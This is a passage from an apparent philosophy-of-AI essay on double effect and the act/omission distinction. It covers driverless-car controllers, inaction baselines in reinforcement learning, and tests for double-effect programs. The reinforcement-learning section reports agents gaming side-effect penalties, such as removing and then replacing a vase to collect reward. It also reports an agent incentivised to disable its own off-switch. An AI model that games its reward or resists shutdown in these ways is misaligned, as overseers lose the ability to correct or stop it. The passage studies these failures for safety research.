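The defence works less well in end-of-life cases. Lyons discusses *Vacco v. Quill*, the 1997 case where the US Supreme Court first explicitly relied on double effect. Terminally ill patients in New York could lawfully refuse life support, but their doctors could not lawfully help them commit suicide. The trial court had justified the difference by saying that a patient without life support dies because nature takes its course. Lyons finds this inadequate and cites an earlier opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia, who saw little sense in forbidding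 someone to walk into the sea while allowing him to sit on the beach until the tide covers him. Scalia also noted that parents who let a baby starve can't defend themselves by saying the death was natural.

In Lyons's view, a doctor differs from the person facing the terrorist because she has a duty to her patient, so she isn't excused just because her act was an omission. She has to show that she met two double-effect conditions, namely that she didn't intend the death and that the benefit of stopping treatment justified it.

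The dispute over terminal sedation also assumes that the doctrine covers omissions. Doctors sedate a dying patient whose pain they can't otherwise control, and don't provide artificial food and fluids. The Supreme Court majority used double effect to defend the practice. Timothy Quill, Rebecca Dresser and Dan Brock replied that double effect, applied consistently, would forbid it, since doctors withhold food and fluids to hasten death. A defender could call switching off a machine an action, but it is harder to say that about never starting artificial feeding.

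Other philosophers explicitly include omissions. Nye, in *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, states the doctrine as covering both causing and allowing harm as a means to an end, and Sharifzadeh cites Foot and Quinn for extending it to letting people die. Quinn did not think this replaced the distinction between doing and allowing harm, which he defended in a companion paper.

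A version of the doctrine that covers only actions is therefore defensible, and a programmer may choose it. But the program should then report that double effect doesn't apply to an omission, not that the omission is permissible. The narrow version also suits many machines poorly. HERA's care robot, for example, is more like a doctor than a stranger facing a terrorist's demand.

### Three repairs

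A programmer who wants double effect to cover omissions could change the program in one of three ways:

- **One test for both.** Omissions have consequences and must meet the same conditions as actions, with the same threshold.
- **Separate thresholds.** The intention and means conditions apply to everything, but proportionality is stricter for harm the agent does than for harm the agent allows.
- **An explicit duty to aid.** An omission passes unless it leaves somebody without help the agent owes them. If it does, it must meet all the conditions.

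To compare the repairs, suppose that under the first and third, the lives saved must outnumber the lives lost. Under separate thresholds, suppose that the number of lives saved must be at least three times the number of people the agent kills, but need only be a tenth of the number the agent allows to die. These figures are only illustrative. Suppose too that the program can detect that the illness in Guinea Pig is a bad means. The doctor owes treatment to all her present patients but not to people who may fall ill later.

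| Option | One test | Separate thresholds | Duty to aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch case: throw the switch | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Switch case: leave it alone | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted for a bystander with no duty to the five |
| Direction of Resources: leave the one untreated | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Direction of Resources: treat the one | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
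| Guinea Pig: leave the one untreated | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Guinea Pig: treat the one | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |

All three repairs distinguish Quinn's two cases, permitting the doctor to leave the patient untreated in Direction of Resources and forbidding it in Guinea Pig. But the repair that uses one test for both acts and omissions leaves the doctor in Guinea Pig with no permissible option. If she treats her patient, she doesn't learn what would have saved five people later, and the program counts those five deaths against her. Treating a sick patient should obviously be allowed. The same repair also obliges the bystander to throw the switch, while most people judge only that he may.

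Separate thresholds avoid both problems. They also handle Kamm's case of five people on each track. The agent must leave the switch alone, because the five lives he would save are fewer than three times the five deaths he would cause. If the side track is empty, he must throw the switch, since leaving it alone would save nobody. With two people ahead and one on the side track, he may not throw it. Woollard considers that plausible, although Kagan assumes that defenders of double effect would allow any switch that reduces the number of deaths.

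The drawback is that the program has to classify every harm as done or allowed, and philosophers disagree about many of those classifications. A threshold also can't explain Foot's case of the doctors who would save five patients by making a gas that kills a sixth. Five people are saved and one is killed, as in the switch case, so any threshold that permits throwing the switch also permits making the gas. The other two repairs also permit making the gas. Woollard accepts that this is a puzzle and thinks that solving it requires either changing double effect or adding a third distinction.

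An explicit duty is easier to check, at least where a contract or professional code sets it out. The modeller can also rank duties. Sharifzadeh describes a doctor who is preparing an injection for one patient when two others arrive who could each survive on half the dose. Giving the drug to the two new patients meets the four standard conditions, but Sharifzadeh thinks it somehow violates the first patient's right to it. A modeller who agreed could rank the duty to the first patient above the duty to the other two.

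But it is a mistake to check for a duty before testing intention. In another of Woollard's pairs of cases, zombies are attacking you and a man called Fred. In the first case, you have one gun and keep it to defend yourself, so Fred dies. In the second, you have plenty of guns but can't shoot your way out. If you throw Fred a gun, he will escape and you will die. If you don't, the zombies will eat him and you can slip away while they feed. Woollard judges that you may keep the gun in the first case but not in the second. Since you would die if you helped in either case, you presumably have no duty to help, and the third repair permits both omissions whatever your reasons.

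A better version would apply the intention and means conditions to every omission and use duties only to decide how much justification an omission needs. It would forbid using Fred as bait, because the feeding that kills him is your means of escape, but it would still allow you to keep your only gun. This version has some support in the Catholic tradition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Peter Cataldo's report that the tradition weighs proportionality along five dimensions, including how strongly the agent is obliged to prevent the harm.

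## Defining inaction for a controller that is always acting

A program in charge of a ventilator can send no command, and an engineer can check what the ventilator does next. The controller of a driverless car cannot do this while the car is moving, because it sends a new steering angle and a new driving or braking force many times a second. Holding the speed steady is a command, and so is switching off both the motor and the brakes. In the planner, the empty action left the lever alone and an automatic event moved the tram. The car's controller moves the vehicle itself, so every command affects where the car goes next, including a command to carry on as before.

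A modeller could treat the driving as background. The double-effect predicate of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord takes a description of the situation as one of its inputs, and they give "the autonomous agent is driving" as an example. But then only departures from driving look like actions. The predicate could test a decision to brake for someone in the road, but if the car kept driving and hit that person, there might be no action to test.

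### A pedestrian 45 metres ahead

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) along a straight road, and a pedestrian is stuck in its lane 45 metres ahead. At least three commands could serve as the null action:

- Repeat the last command. The car keeps its speed and hits the pedestrian at 20 m/s after 45/20 = 2.25 seconds.
- Coast, with the motor and brakes off. If drag slows the car by 0.5 m/s², it hits him at √(20² − 2 × 0.5 × 45) = √355, or about 18.8 m/s.
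- Brake at 8 m/s². The car stops after 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres, with 20 metres to spare.

The planner tests whether an agent does harm by replacing the agent's steps with null actions and checking whether the harm goes away. Suppose a controller holds a car's speed at 20 m/s all the way. If the null action is to repeat the last command, the replacement changes nothing, so the car counts as merely allowing the pedestrian to die. The result is the same if the null action is to coast, assuming that both speeds are fatal. If the null action is to brake, the pedestrian survives, so the car counts as killing him.

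A zero command can have any of three effects, depending on what the command sets. If it sets acceleration, the car holds its speed. If it sets force, the car coasts, and if it sets a target speed, the car brakes to a standstill. If inaction is defined as sending a zero, switching from one kind of command to another can therefore reclassify allowing a death as killing, even though the car drives exactly as before.

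The choice also affects what the car may do. Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, describes a driverless car taking a passenger to hospital down a road too narrow for swerving. If it stops for a pedestrian trapped in the road, the passenger will die, and if it doesn't stop, it will crush the pedestrian. With the speeds and distances above and a hospital a few kilometres away, the do-no-harm principle gives these verdicts:

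| Null action | Driving on | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last command | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Coast | Permitted | Permitted |
| Brake | Forbidden | Permitted |

In the first row, the passenger would live if the car carried on, so braking counts as killing the passenger. In the second row, the coasting car would hit the pedestrian and stop after about 400 metres. Both people die in that baseline, so neither option causes a death that coasting would have avoided. Woollard thinks the car obviously must stop, and only the last row gives that result.

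### What sampling does to omissions

At 50 cycles a second, the controller makes about 112 decisions before the car reaches the pedestrian. Under Berreby and colleagues' rules, every available action that the agent doesn't perform is an omission. If the controller can choose from 21 steering angles and 21 levels of braking or acceleration, it has 441 possible commands and omits 440 of them in each cycle. Over 112 cycles, or just over two seconds, that makes 49,280 omissions. At 100 cycles a second the number would roughly double, although the car would move in the same way.

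Most of these omissions don't matter, but it is hard to say which ones do. One cycle of braking lasts 0.02 seconds and slows the car by 0.16 m/s. If the modeller changes only one command to braking, the car still hits the pedestrian at more than 19.8 m/s, so no single failure to brake is a but-for cause of his death. At the pond, by contrast, each of the ten swimmers could have saved the child alone, so each omission was a but-for cause.

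The result changes if the controller can respond after the changed command. The car needs 25 metres to stop, so it can travel for one second, or 20 metres, before it has to start braking. For roughly the first 50 cycles, failing to brake makes no difference because the controller can still brake in the next cycle, but after that, braking comes too late.

| Assumption about the other commands | Failures to brake that are but-for causes |
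|---|---|
| They stay as they were | None |
| The controller does its best from the next cycle on | One, about a second in |
| They all change to braking together | The whole series, as a group |

The sampling rate also matters for Berreby and colleagues' rule that an agent can't perform an action it omitted at the previous step. A controller that holds its speed in one cycle has omitted the other 440 commands, so in the next cycle it can only hold its speed again. It can brake in the cycle after that, because a command that wasn't available doesn't count as omitted. At 50 cycles a second, the rule delays braking by 0.02 seconds, in which the car travels 40 centimetres. With steps of one second, a car that held its speed at the start would have to hold it again at one second, the last moment when braking could work. It couldn't brake until two seconds, when the pedestrian would be five metres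 away.

One option is to define omissions at a higher level than commands. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture that separates moral reasoning from moment-to-moment control. One module decides which types of extended action are permissible, another chooses the individual commands, and a guard checks that the commands fit the permitted types. The researchers separate them because, they argue, norms apply to descriptions such as "respect privacy" rather than to particular sequences of outputs. At this level, the 49,280 omissions become the single omission of not braking for the pedestrian.

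The modeller still has to connect the two levels, which Jahn and colleagues acknowledge is difficult when outcomes are uncertain. Holding the speed in cycle 10 leaves time to brake for the pedestrian, but holding it in cycle 60 doesn't. The model therefore needs a deadline, which depends on how hard the car can brake and how wet the road is.

### Inaction baselines in reinforcement learning

The same problem came up in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. An agent rewarded only for crossing a room quickly has no reason to walk around a vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore subtract a penalty:

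```
total reward = task reward − β × distance(current state, baseline state)
```

The number β sets how much side effects matter. Using the starting state as the baseline can give the agent a reason to interfere with events around it, as Krakovna and colleagues show in a small simulated restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. Once the customer has eaten, the world can't return to its starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the sushi off the belt. The agents did this with two of the three distance measures they tried.

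The inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But if the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for removing it, then keeping the vase intact counts as a side effect because the vase breaks in the baseline. Under five out of eight versions of the penalty, agents took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put the vase back.

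Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to stop this. It compares each action with doing nothing at that step only, so the agent pays for moving the vase once and gains nothing by putting it back. Their penalty is:

```
penalty(s, a) = sum over goals i of  | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing) |
```

Here Q_i(*s*, *a*) is the reward the agent could expect for goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The goals are random, and as few as five were enough to discourage side effects in the small test environments.

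By construction, doing nothing has a penalty of zero, which Turner and colleagues count as an advantage. In the car, if doing nothing means holding the speed, driving into the pedestrian incurs no penalty. Braking at the last possible moment might incur one, because the formula penalizes improvements as well as losses, and some goals are easier to achieve if the pedestrian is alive. Turner and colleagues had a good reason to include improvements, since an agent penalized only for losses could prevent its own shutdown without penalty.

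Turner and colleagues' off-switch example has the same structure as the first 50 cycles before the collision. An agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so disabling it immediately has a penalty of only 1. Comparing that action with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250 at the discount rate used in their experiments. They suggest simulating several steps of inaction after the action, so that its delayed effects show up.

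This repair also has problems. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), an agent has to open the front door to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation adds the penalty for the broken vase when the agent opens the door, whether or not the agent closes it afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no incentive to prevent it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore return to running the baseline from the start.

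David Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out another drawback of simulating only inaction after the first step. (This is not the Lindner who worked on HERA.) In such a simulation, an agent can jump but can't prepare to land. Similarly, a car that began to overtake would never steer back into its lane.

A more basic difficulty for a car is that doing nothing can be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) assume a null action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. They imagine an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest "following the road" as a better default but say that this is hard to define without reference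 to the task. David Lindner and colleagues add that running the baseline from the start doesn't help if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. They call the design of safe baselines for continuous control an open problem.

The two groups also disagree about what the baseline should be. David Lindner and colleagues think it should be a safe policy, meaning a rule for choosing commands that harms neither the agent nor its surroundings. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues say it should represent what happens by default, safe or not. If the default has bad outcomes, they write, "the agent does not cause these outcomes", so the outcomes aren't side effects of its actions. That is reasonable for a robot walking past a conveyor belt it didn't start, but much less so for a controller that has been driving the car all along. Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of baseline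 to future work.

More recent papers have mostly kept the null action. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline, partly because it ensures that not acting has no penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) restates Turner and colleagues' method with a "distinguished baseline action", which someone still has to specify.

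*RLVP* (2026) goes further and recommends penalising commission but never omission. This rule is hard to apply to a car. Holding the speed could be a commission, because the controller sends a command to do it, but it is also a failure to brake. The paper also reports an "inaction trap", in which agents trained on a penalty alone, with no reward for finishing the task, never finished it. This is a practical reason not to rely on penalties alone.

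Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, replace the null action with a separate set of probabilities for how the world develops if nobody deploys the agent. These probabilities give a baseline value, and performance below it is detrimental. To decide whether the shortfall is catastrophic, they compare it with the difference between the baseline value and the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. In a small worked example, these two values are about 7.8 and 0, so an agent that loses half of the difference scores about 3.9.

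This is a sensible way to judge whether to deploy a system, and it doesn't depend on how the commands are encoded. But it evaluates the whole deployment rather than the choice at 45 metres. If driverless cars killed fewer people than the human drivers they replaced, they could perform above the baseline overall even if one ran over a pedestrian it could easily have avoided.

Comparing an outcome with what would have happened if the agent had not existed also does not reliably distinguish doing from allowing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from Shelly Kagan in which a prince squanders his inheritance and starves after his elder brother, the king, refuses him food. If the king had never existed, the prince would have inherited the throne and survived, yet the king merely allows him to starve. Similarly, if a driverless taxi replaced a human driver who would have stopped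 for an injured hiker, this comparison would count the taxi as killing the hiker by driving past.

### A fallback manoeuvre as the default

Engineers already specify what an automated car should do when nothing else is controlling it. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, provides for a minimum risk manoeuvre. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car slows down in its lane, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². This manoeuvre fits David Lindner and colleagues' idea of a baseline that experts design to be safe. It is also useful because designers settle it before any particular accident and a test driver can see what it does.

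This fallback gives a mixed result as a baseline for the pedestrian case. At 4 m/s² the car needs 50 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at √(20² − 2 × 4 × 45), or about 6.3 m/s, which most people would survive. Compared with this baseline, driving on at 20 m/s kills him, which seems the right description. But braking at only 4 m/s² would count as doing him no harm, even though full braking would have stopped the car 20 metres short of him. The regulation provides for harder emergency braking when a collision is imminent, so a modeller who uses the fallback for an unresponsive driver has picked the wrong manoeuvre for this case.

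Some safety systems calculate a default for each situation instead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) discusses safeguards that replace an unsafe command with a safe one. Designers often add a penalty whenever the safeguard intervenes, commonly the squared distance between the two commands. Suppose the safeguard picks the gentlest braking that will stop the car in time, which at 45 metres is 20²/(2 × 45) = 4.4 m/s². The penalty is then 4.4², or about 20, for a request to hold the speed and about 16 for a request to coast. If the pedestrian were 30 metres away, the penalty for holding the speed would be about 44.

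This improves on the stepwise inaction baseline because it always penalizes driving at somebody, and the penalty grows as the gap closes. But the designers must first decide which commands are safe, and for whom. In the hospital case, braking is safe for the pedestrian but fatal for the passenger.

### The driver, the bystander and the train

Philosophers' criteria for doing and allowing harm don't start from a list of commands, so they might avoid some of these problems. In Foot's trolley case, the driver kills the five if he stays on course, while Thomson's bystander lets them die if he does nothing. Both could sit still, so the difference must lie in how each is related to the trolley.

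A controller that has been driving the car resembles the driver, while an emergency braking system that only monitors a human driver is closer to the bystander. If neither sends a braking command, the first arguably kills the pedestrian and the second fails to save him. A definition of inaction based only on commands doesn't distinguish these cases.

In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, Woollard reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary cars. If a car skids towards a pedestrian and its driver is too frightened to swerve, she still does harm, although she has merely refrained from acting. Woollard explains that people treat a traditional vehicle as an extension of the driver's body, so the driver counts as doing what the car does.

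Quinn gives a different explanation. In a case of his that Woollard quotes, a train is carrying an agent to rescue five people when the agent sees a man trapped on the track. The agent could stop the train, but freeing the man would take too long for the five to be saved. Quinn argues that letting the train continue is a way of doing harm, which he calls "a kind of complicity", because the agent controls the train and wants it to go on for the sake of the five.

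The hospital car seems to meet both of Quinn's conditions, if a program can have intentions, since it controls its own movement and continues for the sake of its passenger. A car whose sensors miss the pedestrian is harder to classify, because it intends to keep moving but has no plan that involves driving over anybody. Woollard's frightened driver is a counterexample to the intention condition, since she does harm without intending the car to stay on course. Woollard also argues that control and intention aren't sufficient for doing harm. If a man sees a log rolling towards his enemy and could easily block it, but doesn't because he wants it to hit his enemy, he allows the harm rather than doing it.

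Quinn's train case is also a problem for double effect. The agent doesn't intend the man's death, the rescue would go just as well if the track were empty, and five lives outweigh one. The case therefore seems to pass all four conditions, even if the program requires three lives saved for every person the agent kills. Foot's lethal gas case raised the same difficulty.

### Counting the other ways to drive

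Jonathan Bennett's test for distinguishing doing harm from allowing it has the advantage that a computer could carry it out. As Sepielli states it in *How to Challenge Common-Sense Morality*, an agent does harm if few of the ways she could have moved her body would have led to it, and allows harm if most of them would have.

The car's options are the accelerations that its controller could hold steadily, from braking at 8 m/s² to speeding up at 3 m/s², with equal weight for equal ranges. Only braking at 4.4 m/s² or more avoids hitting the pedestrian. The other 68% of the range leads to a collision, so driving on counts as allowing his death. At 100 metres, braking at 2 m/s² would be enough and only 45% of the range leads to a collision, so driving on counts as doing harm. The classification changes at 80 metres, so a car that kept driving on would go from killing the pedestrian to merely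 letting him die as it got closer.

Oddly, a more powerful motor can change driving on from doing to allowing. If the car can accelerate at 6 m/s², the proportion of options that lead to a collision at 100 metres rises from 45% to 57%, which is enough to change the classification. Including steering would probably reverse it again, since most steering angles miss the pedestrian, even if many of them put the car in a ditch.

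A stricter way to apply the test follows Sepielli's wording, which requires that the victim be harmed "when and how he was". Few other commands would hit the pedestrian after exactly 2.25 seconds at exactly 20 m/s, so on this reading driving on counts as doing harm. But so would almost any harm a car causes, because small changes in speed always change when and how the harm happens.

Sepielli sets out the test as part of Bennett's argument that doing harm is no worse than allowing it. If the distinction is only between few and most alternatives, it is hard to see why it should matter morally. The car example supports this, because the power of the motor clearly shouldn't affect whether the controller may run someone over. But a defender of the distinction who shares Woollard's view of the frightened driver has a reason to reject the test rather than the distinction. The test probably counts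 the driver as merely allowing the death, because most of the ways she could have moved her body wouldn't have turned the car away.

### Woollard on driverless cars

On Woollard's own account, an agent does harm if an unbroken chain of substantial facts leads from the agent's behaviour to the harm. A substantial fact is, roughly, a fact that something is the case rather than that something isn't, although the absence of something people take for granted can also count. If Bob pushes a boulder down a slope and it crushes Victor, every fact in the chain is substantial. If the boulder is already rolling and Bob doesn't drive his car into its path, the chain includes a negative fact about Bob's own car, that it isn't in the way, so he merely allows the death.

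This gives a plausible answer for the pedestrian, because the car moves along the road and hits him, and both facts are positive whether the last command was zero, a repeat or nothing at all. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* (Woollard, 2024), a rescuer is on the way to save two people. It seems permissible for the rescuer to keep going rather than stop to free a third person, Charlie, but not to push a boulder onto him to get through. The account also distinguishes a car that drives past Charlie from one that drives over him, even though the controller could send the same commands in both cases.

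The chain has to begin with somebody's behaviour, though, and Woollard doubts that existing concepts settle whose behaviour a driverless car's movement is. Duncan Purves and colleagues argue that such machines aren't agents and are closer to natural disasters such as lightning strikes, which don't violate anyone's rights. Christian List argues that driverless cars could be designed to make moral judgements and bear responsibility. Woollard thinks that society may have to adopt a convention, either treating some person as acting through the car or treating the car as if it were an agent. She rules out exempting driverless cars from the constraint against doing harm, because the hospital car would then be allowed to run over the pedestrian.

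She also questions the other half of the distinction, the permission to allow harm. People need this permission because their bodies belong to them, and a duty to prevent every harm would put their bodies at everyone else's disposal. An empty car has no such claim to itself, and technical difficulties aside, requiring it to intervene doesn't demand more of its programmers, since they have to specify its behaviour in the situation either way.

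This is a strong objection to giving a machine's inaction special treatment. A program with a much lower threshold for harm it allows than for harm it does would copy a privilege that exists to protect human beings. The objection is weaker when the car has passengers. If the car drives into the path of a crash to protect others, it puts its passengers at risk through no action of their own. Woollard says that the permission to allow harm then becomes a constraint against harming the passengers, and that the distinction between doing and allowing harm takes on elements of double effect.

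### Command, policy, fallback or duty

A modeller can define a car's inaction in four main ways. Defining it by command means picking one signal, such as repeating the last one. A definition by policy picks a rule for the whole journey, such as following the lane at the present speed. A fallback is a manoeuvre that engineers have chosen in advance, and a duty is whatever the law or another outside standard requires. The table tests them on three cases:

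- The car hits a pedestrian in its lane when it could have stopped.
- The car drives past an injured hiker, who would have survived if it had stopped. The law doesn't require it to stop.
- The car stops in its lane for no reason, and a lorry runs into it, injuring the lorry driver.

Most people would probably say that the car does harm to the pedestrian and the lorry driver but only allows the harm to the hiker.

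| Inaction means | Pedestrian | Hiker | Lorry driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command: repeat the last one | Allows | Allows | Does |
| Policy: follow the lane at the present speed | Allows | Allows | Does |
| Fallback: stop in the lane | Does | Does | Allows |
| Duty: obey traffic law | Does | Allows | Does |

On a straight road, defining inaction as repeating the last command gives the same results as defining it as continuing the current policy. The policy definition is better on a bend, where repeating the last steering angle could take the car off the road, and it doesn't depend on the sampling rate. Under either definition, a car that carries straight on into a pedestrian can't be condemned for it, because carrying on counts as inaction. Defining inaction as the fallback of stopping gives the right result in that case, but then every journey past a person in need counts as a killing, and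 any harm that comes from stopping is excused.

Only the duty matches the expected answers in all three cases. It does so because traffic law already distinguishes between people in the road and people beside it, so the moral judgement is made before the program runs. That is less of a problem here than it was for the ventilator, since drivers and regulators agreed on most of these rules long before anyone wrote a controller. A modeller could combine the duty with Jahn and colleagues' extended actions, so that the program evaluates whether the car braked in time rather than what it sent in each cycle.

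The duty does not settle cases that the law does not cover. In a case from Geoff Keeling that Woollard discusses, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. An empty driverless car can either brake, in which case the pedestrians will die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, which will kill him but save them. Keeling thinks it would be too demanding to require the car to intervene. Woollard replies that nobody in the car would be making a sacrifice. She thinks regulators could reasonably require driverless cars to minimise traffic deaths as a condition of using the roads, if people generally agreed that intervening was permissible and the law protected those responsible for the car. Under a duty-based baseline, that rule would make accelerating into the motorcyclist the default, and a car that braked would be doing harm to the pedestrians.

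## Testing a model for hidden assumptions about inaction

A reviewer can expose many hidden assumptions in a double-effect program by changing only one part of the model and seeing whether the verdict changes. These six checks cover the main choices a modeller makes about inaction.

| Change to the input | Result to expect | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add doing nothing as an explicit option, then vary the stakes | A verdict on doing nothing that depends on the stakes | The program passes, rejects or ignores inaction automatically |
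| 2. Swap the names, so that the old null option has an action's name, and leave the physics alone | The same verdict for each course of events | The verdict depends on a label |
| 3. Mirror the switch case, so that inaction kills one and action kills five | Leaving the switch alone is permissible and throwing it is not | The program favours acting, or can't return inaction as an answer |
| 4. Replace an action with the end of a continuing one | The same verdict, or a change that a morally relevant fact in the model explains | The choice of which fluents persist decides who does harm |
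| 5. Halve the time step and keep all durations the same in seconds | The same verdict | A score or rule counts steps instead of time |
| 6. Re-run the model with each plausible baseline | A table of verdicts | A single answer hides a disputed choice |

### Changing the options

To check whether a program judges inaction, a reviewer can run the switch case twice, first with five people on the track ahead and nobody on the side track, then with both tracks empty. Leaving the switch alone should be wrong in the first run and fine in the second. The planner's do-no-harm principle permits leaving it alone in both. HERA's published table would mark this choice "N/A" in both, which is acceptable only if the programmers meant double effect to cover actions alone. The predicate of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord rejects it in both. Lowering their utility threshold wouldn't help, because another condition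 requires the agent to intend a good effect of the action, and doing nothing has no effects in their model.

For the renaming check, suppose the modeller calls leaving the switch alone "steering to the main track" and calls throwing it "refraining from steering". The same people die as before. But HERA's rule that refraining appears in no equation now makes both the five deaths and the one man's survival consequences of steering. HERA's do-no-harm principle then reverses both of its verdicts:

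| Course of events | Original names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|
| The one man dies | Throwing: forbidden | Refraining: permitted |
| The five die | Refraining: permitted | Steering: forbidden |

The planner passes this check because it identifies inaction by its lack of effects rather than its name. Language models can fail a similar check. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that the models' answers to moral questions were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

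In the mirrored switch case, the trolley is heading for one man and five people are on the side track. On a literal reading of HERA's double effect, throwing the switch scores −4 and refraining still scores 0, so the program forbids both. If the model instead has a single variable for throwing the switch, leaving it alone scores +4 and passes.

The original and mirrored cases are most informative as a pair, as in *OMIT the Action*, which also counts acting in both versions as action bias. A double-effect program needs a further test, because it might leave the switch alone both times on principle, if it requires more than five lives saved for each life taken. The reviewer can keep adding people to the main track and see whether the verdict changes. It will change at some number if the program is applying a threshold, but not if the program automatically permits inaction.

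### Changing time and the baseline

If the switch has a spring, the agent can divert the trolley by ending a continuing action instead of starting a new one. The lever points to the main track only while the agent holds it, and letting go sends the trolley towards the one man. The planner's do-no-harm principle permits letting go, as it did when the grip on the rope had to be renewed, but forbids pulling an ordinary lever with the same result.

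Unlike a new name, the spring changes the facts of the case, so a new verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. The reviewer should ask the modeller which fact justifies the new verdict, and then change that fact too. If the modeller says that the agent may withdraw protection she was providing herself, the reviewer can have somebody else provide it. If the verdict is still the same, the modeller's explanation doesn't describe what the program does.

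Halving the time step exposes a problem in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's utility condition, because its total grows with the number of steps while its threshold stays fixed. Suppose two people are ahead and one is on the side track, the program counts prevented deaths, and the crash is immediate. Throwing the switch then scores +1 per step. With a threshold of 3 and a two-second horizon, throwing the switch fails if steps last one second, because the total is 2, but passes if they last half a second, because the total is 4. Multiplying each value by the length of its step removes the problem, since the total is then 2 either way. The same check finds rules that depend on "the next step", such as the ban that delayed the driverless car's braking.

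For the baseline check, suppose a program has taken over a switch from a human signaller, who would have diverted the trolley from the five to the one. Railway rules also say that a runaway trolley must go to the track with fewer people. These are the verdicts of a principle that forbids leaving anyone worse off than in the baseline:

| Baseline | Throwing the switch | Leaving it alone |
|---|---|---|
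| The program does nothing | Forbidden | Permitted |
| The program is absent and the signaller acts | Permitted | Forbidden |
| The program follows the railway rules | Permitted | Forbidden |
| The program takes the best alternative to the option under review | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The whole table shows that the verdict depends on what the program replaced and which rules apply, and a reviewer can investigate both. Someone who saw only the first row would think the program had identified a reason to let five people die.

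### People's judgments of acts and omissions

A model can pass all six checks and still give bad verdicts, so modellers often compare its verdicts with people's judgments. People tend to judge a harmful act as worse than an equally harmful omission, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Researchers usually test for it by describing the same harm as the result of either an act or an omission and comparing how people rate the two.

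*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 49 effects from 21 samples, estimates the average difference between responses to action and inaction at 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The difference was larger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. There were some signs of publication bias, but the effect remained after most corrections for it. The evidence that people distinguish between action and inaction is therefore fairly good, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The effect also can't be used to set a proportionality threshold, because we can't infer from a gap on a rating scale how many lives saved would justify killing one person.

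People's judgments may also depend on the assumptions the modeller is trying to test. Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020), in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, use the concept of normality to connect the various effects of action and inaction. If they are right, survey answers partly reflect what participants consider normal in a situation, and a modeller who uses those answers to rank worlds by normality builds participants' expectations into the model.

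### Robots that fail to act

People may also hold machines to a different standard. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues ran two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Participants read about a human or a robot who could sacrifice one person to save several. They expected the sacrifice more strongly from the robot than from the human, and blamed the robot more for not making it. Scheutz and Malle report that 71% of participants in the first experiment found the sacrifice permissible in this story, where the death was a side effect. They also wrote a version that emphasised using the person as a means, and expected fewer people to accept the sacrifice.

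Three follow-up experiments gave less clear results. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz describe a coal mine where a train without brakes is carrying four miners towards a wall. A repairman, a robot or an AI system can switch the train to a side rail, where it will kill one miner. Participants rated how much blame the agent deserved, on a slider from none to the most possible. The third experiment replaced the switch with a chute that would drop a heavy cart onto the tracks. The table shows average blame under neutral wording in the first and third experiments.

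| Experiment | Human who acts | Human who doesn't | Robot that acts | Robot that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (633 people), with pictures of a mechanical robot | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Third (423 people), text only | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Third, with a picture of a mechanical robot | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |

The second experiment, the largest with 941 people, didn't replicate the result. Participants blamed the mechanical robot more for acting than for not acting, as they did the human. In the first and third experiments, the unusual pattern appeared only for a mechanical-looking robot. When the picture showed a humanoid robot with the same description, people judged it much as they judged the human. In the first experiment, the difference also disappeared when the text said that the agent would "direct the train toward the single miner".

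None of the three experiments found a reliable difference of this kind in participants' judgments of whether the decision was morally wrong, as opposed to how much blame the agent deserved. This limits what the experiments can show about a double-effect program, whose verdict is about permissibility. About a third of participants in the first two experiments also explicitly rejected the idea of blaming a machine.

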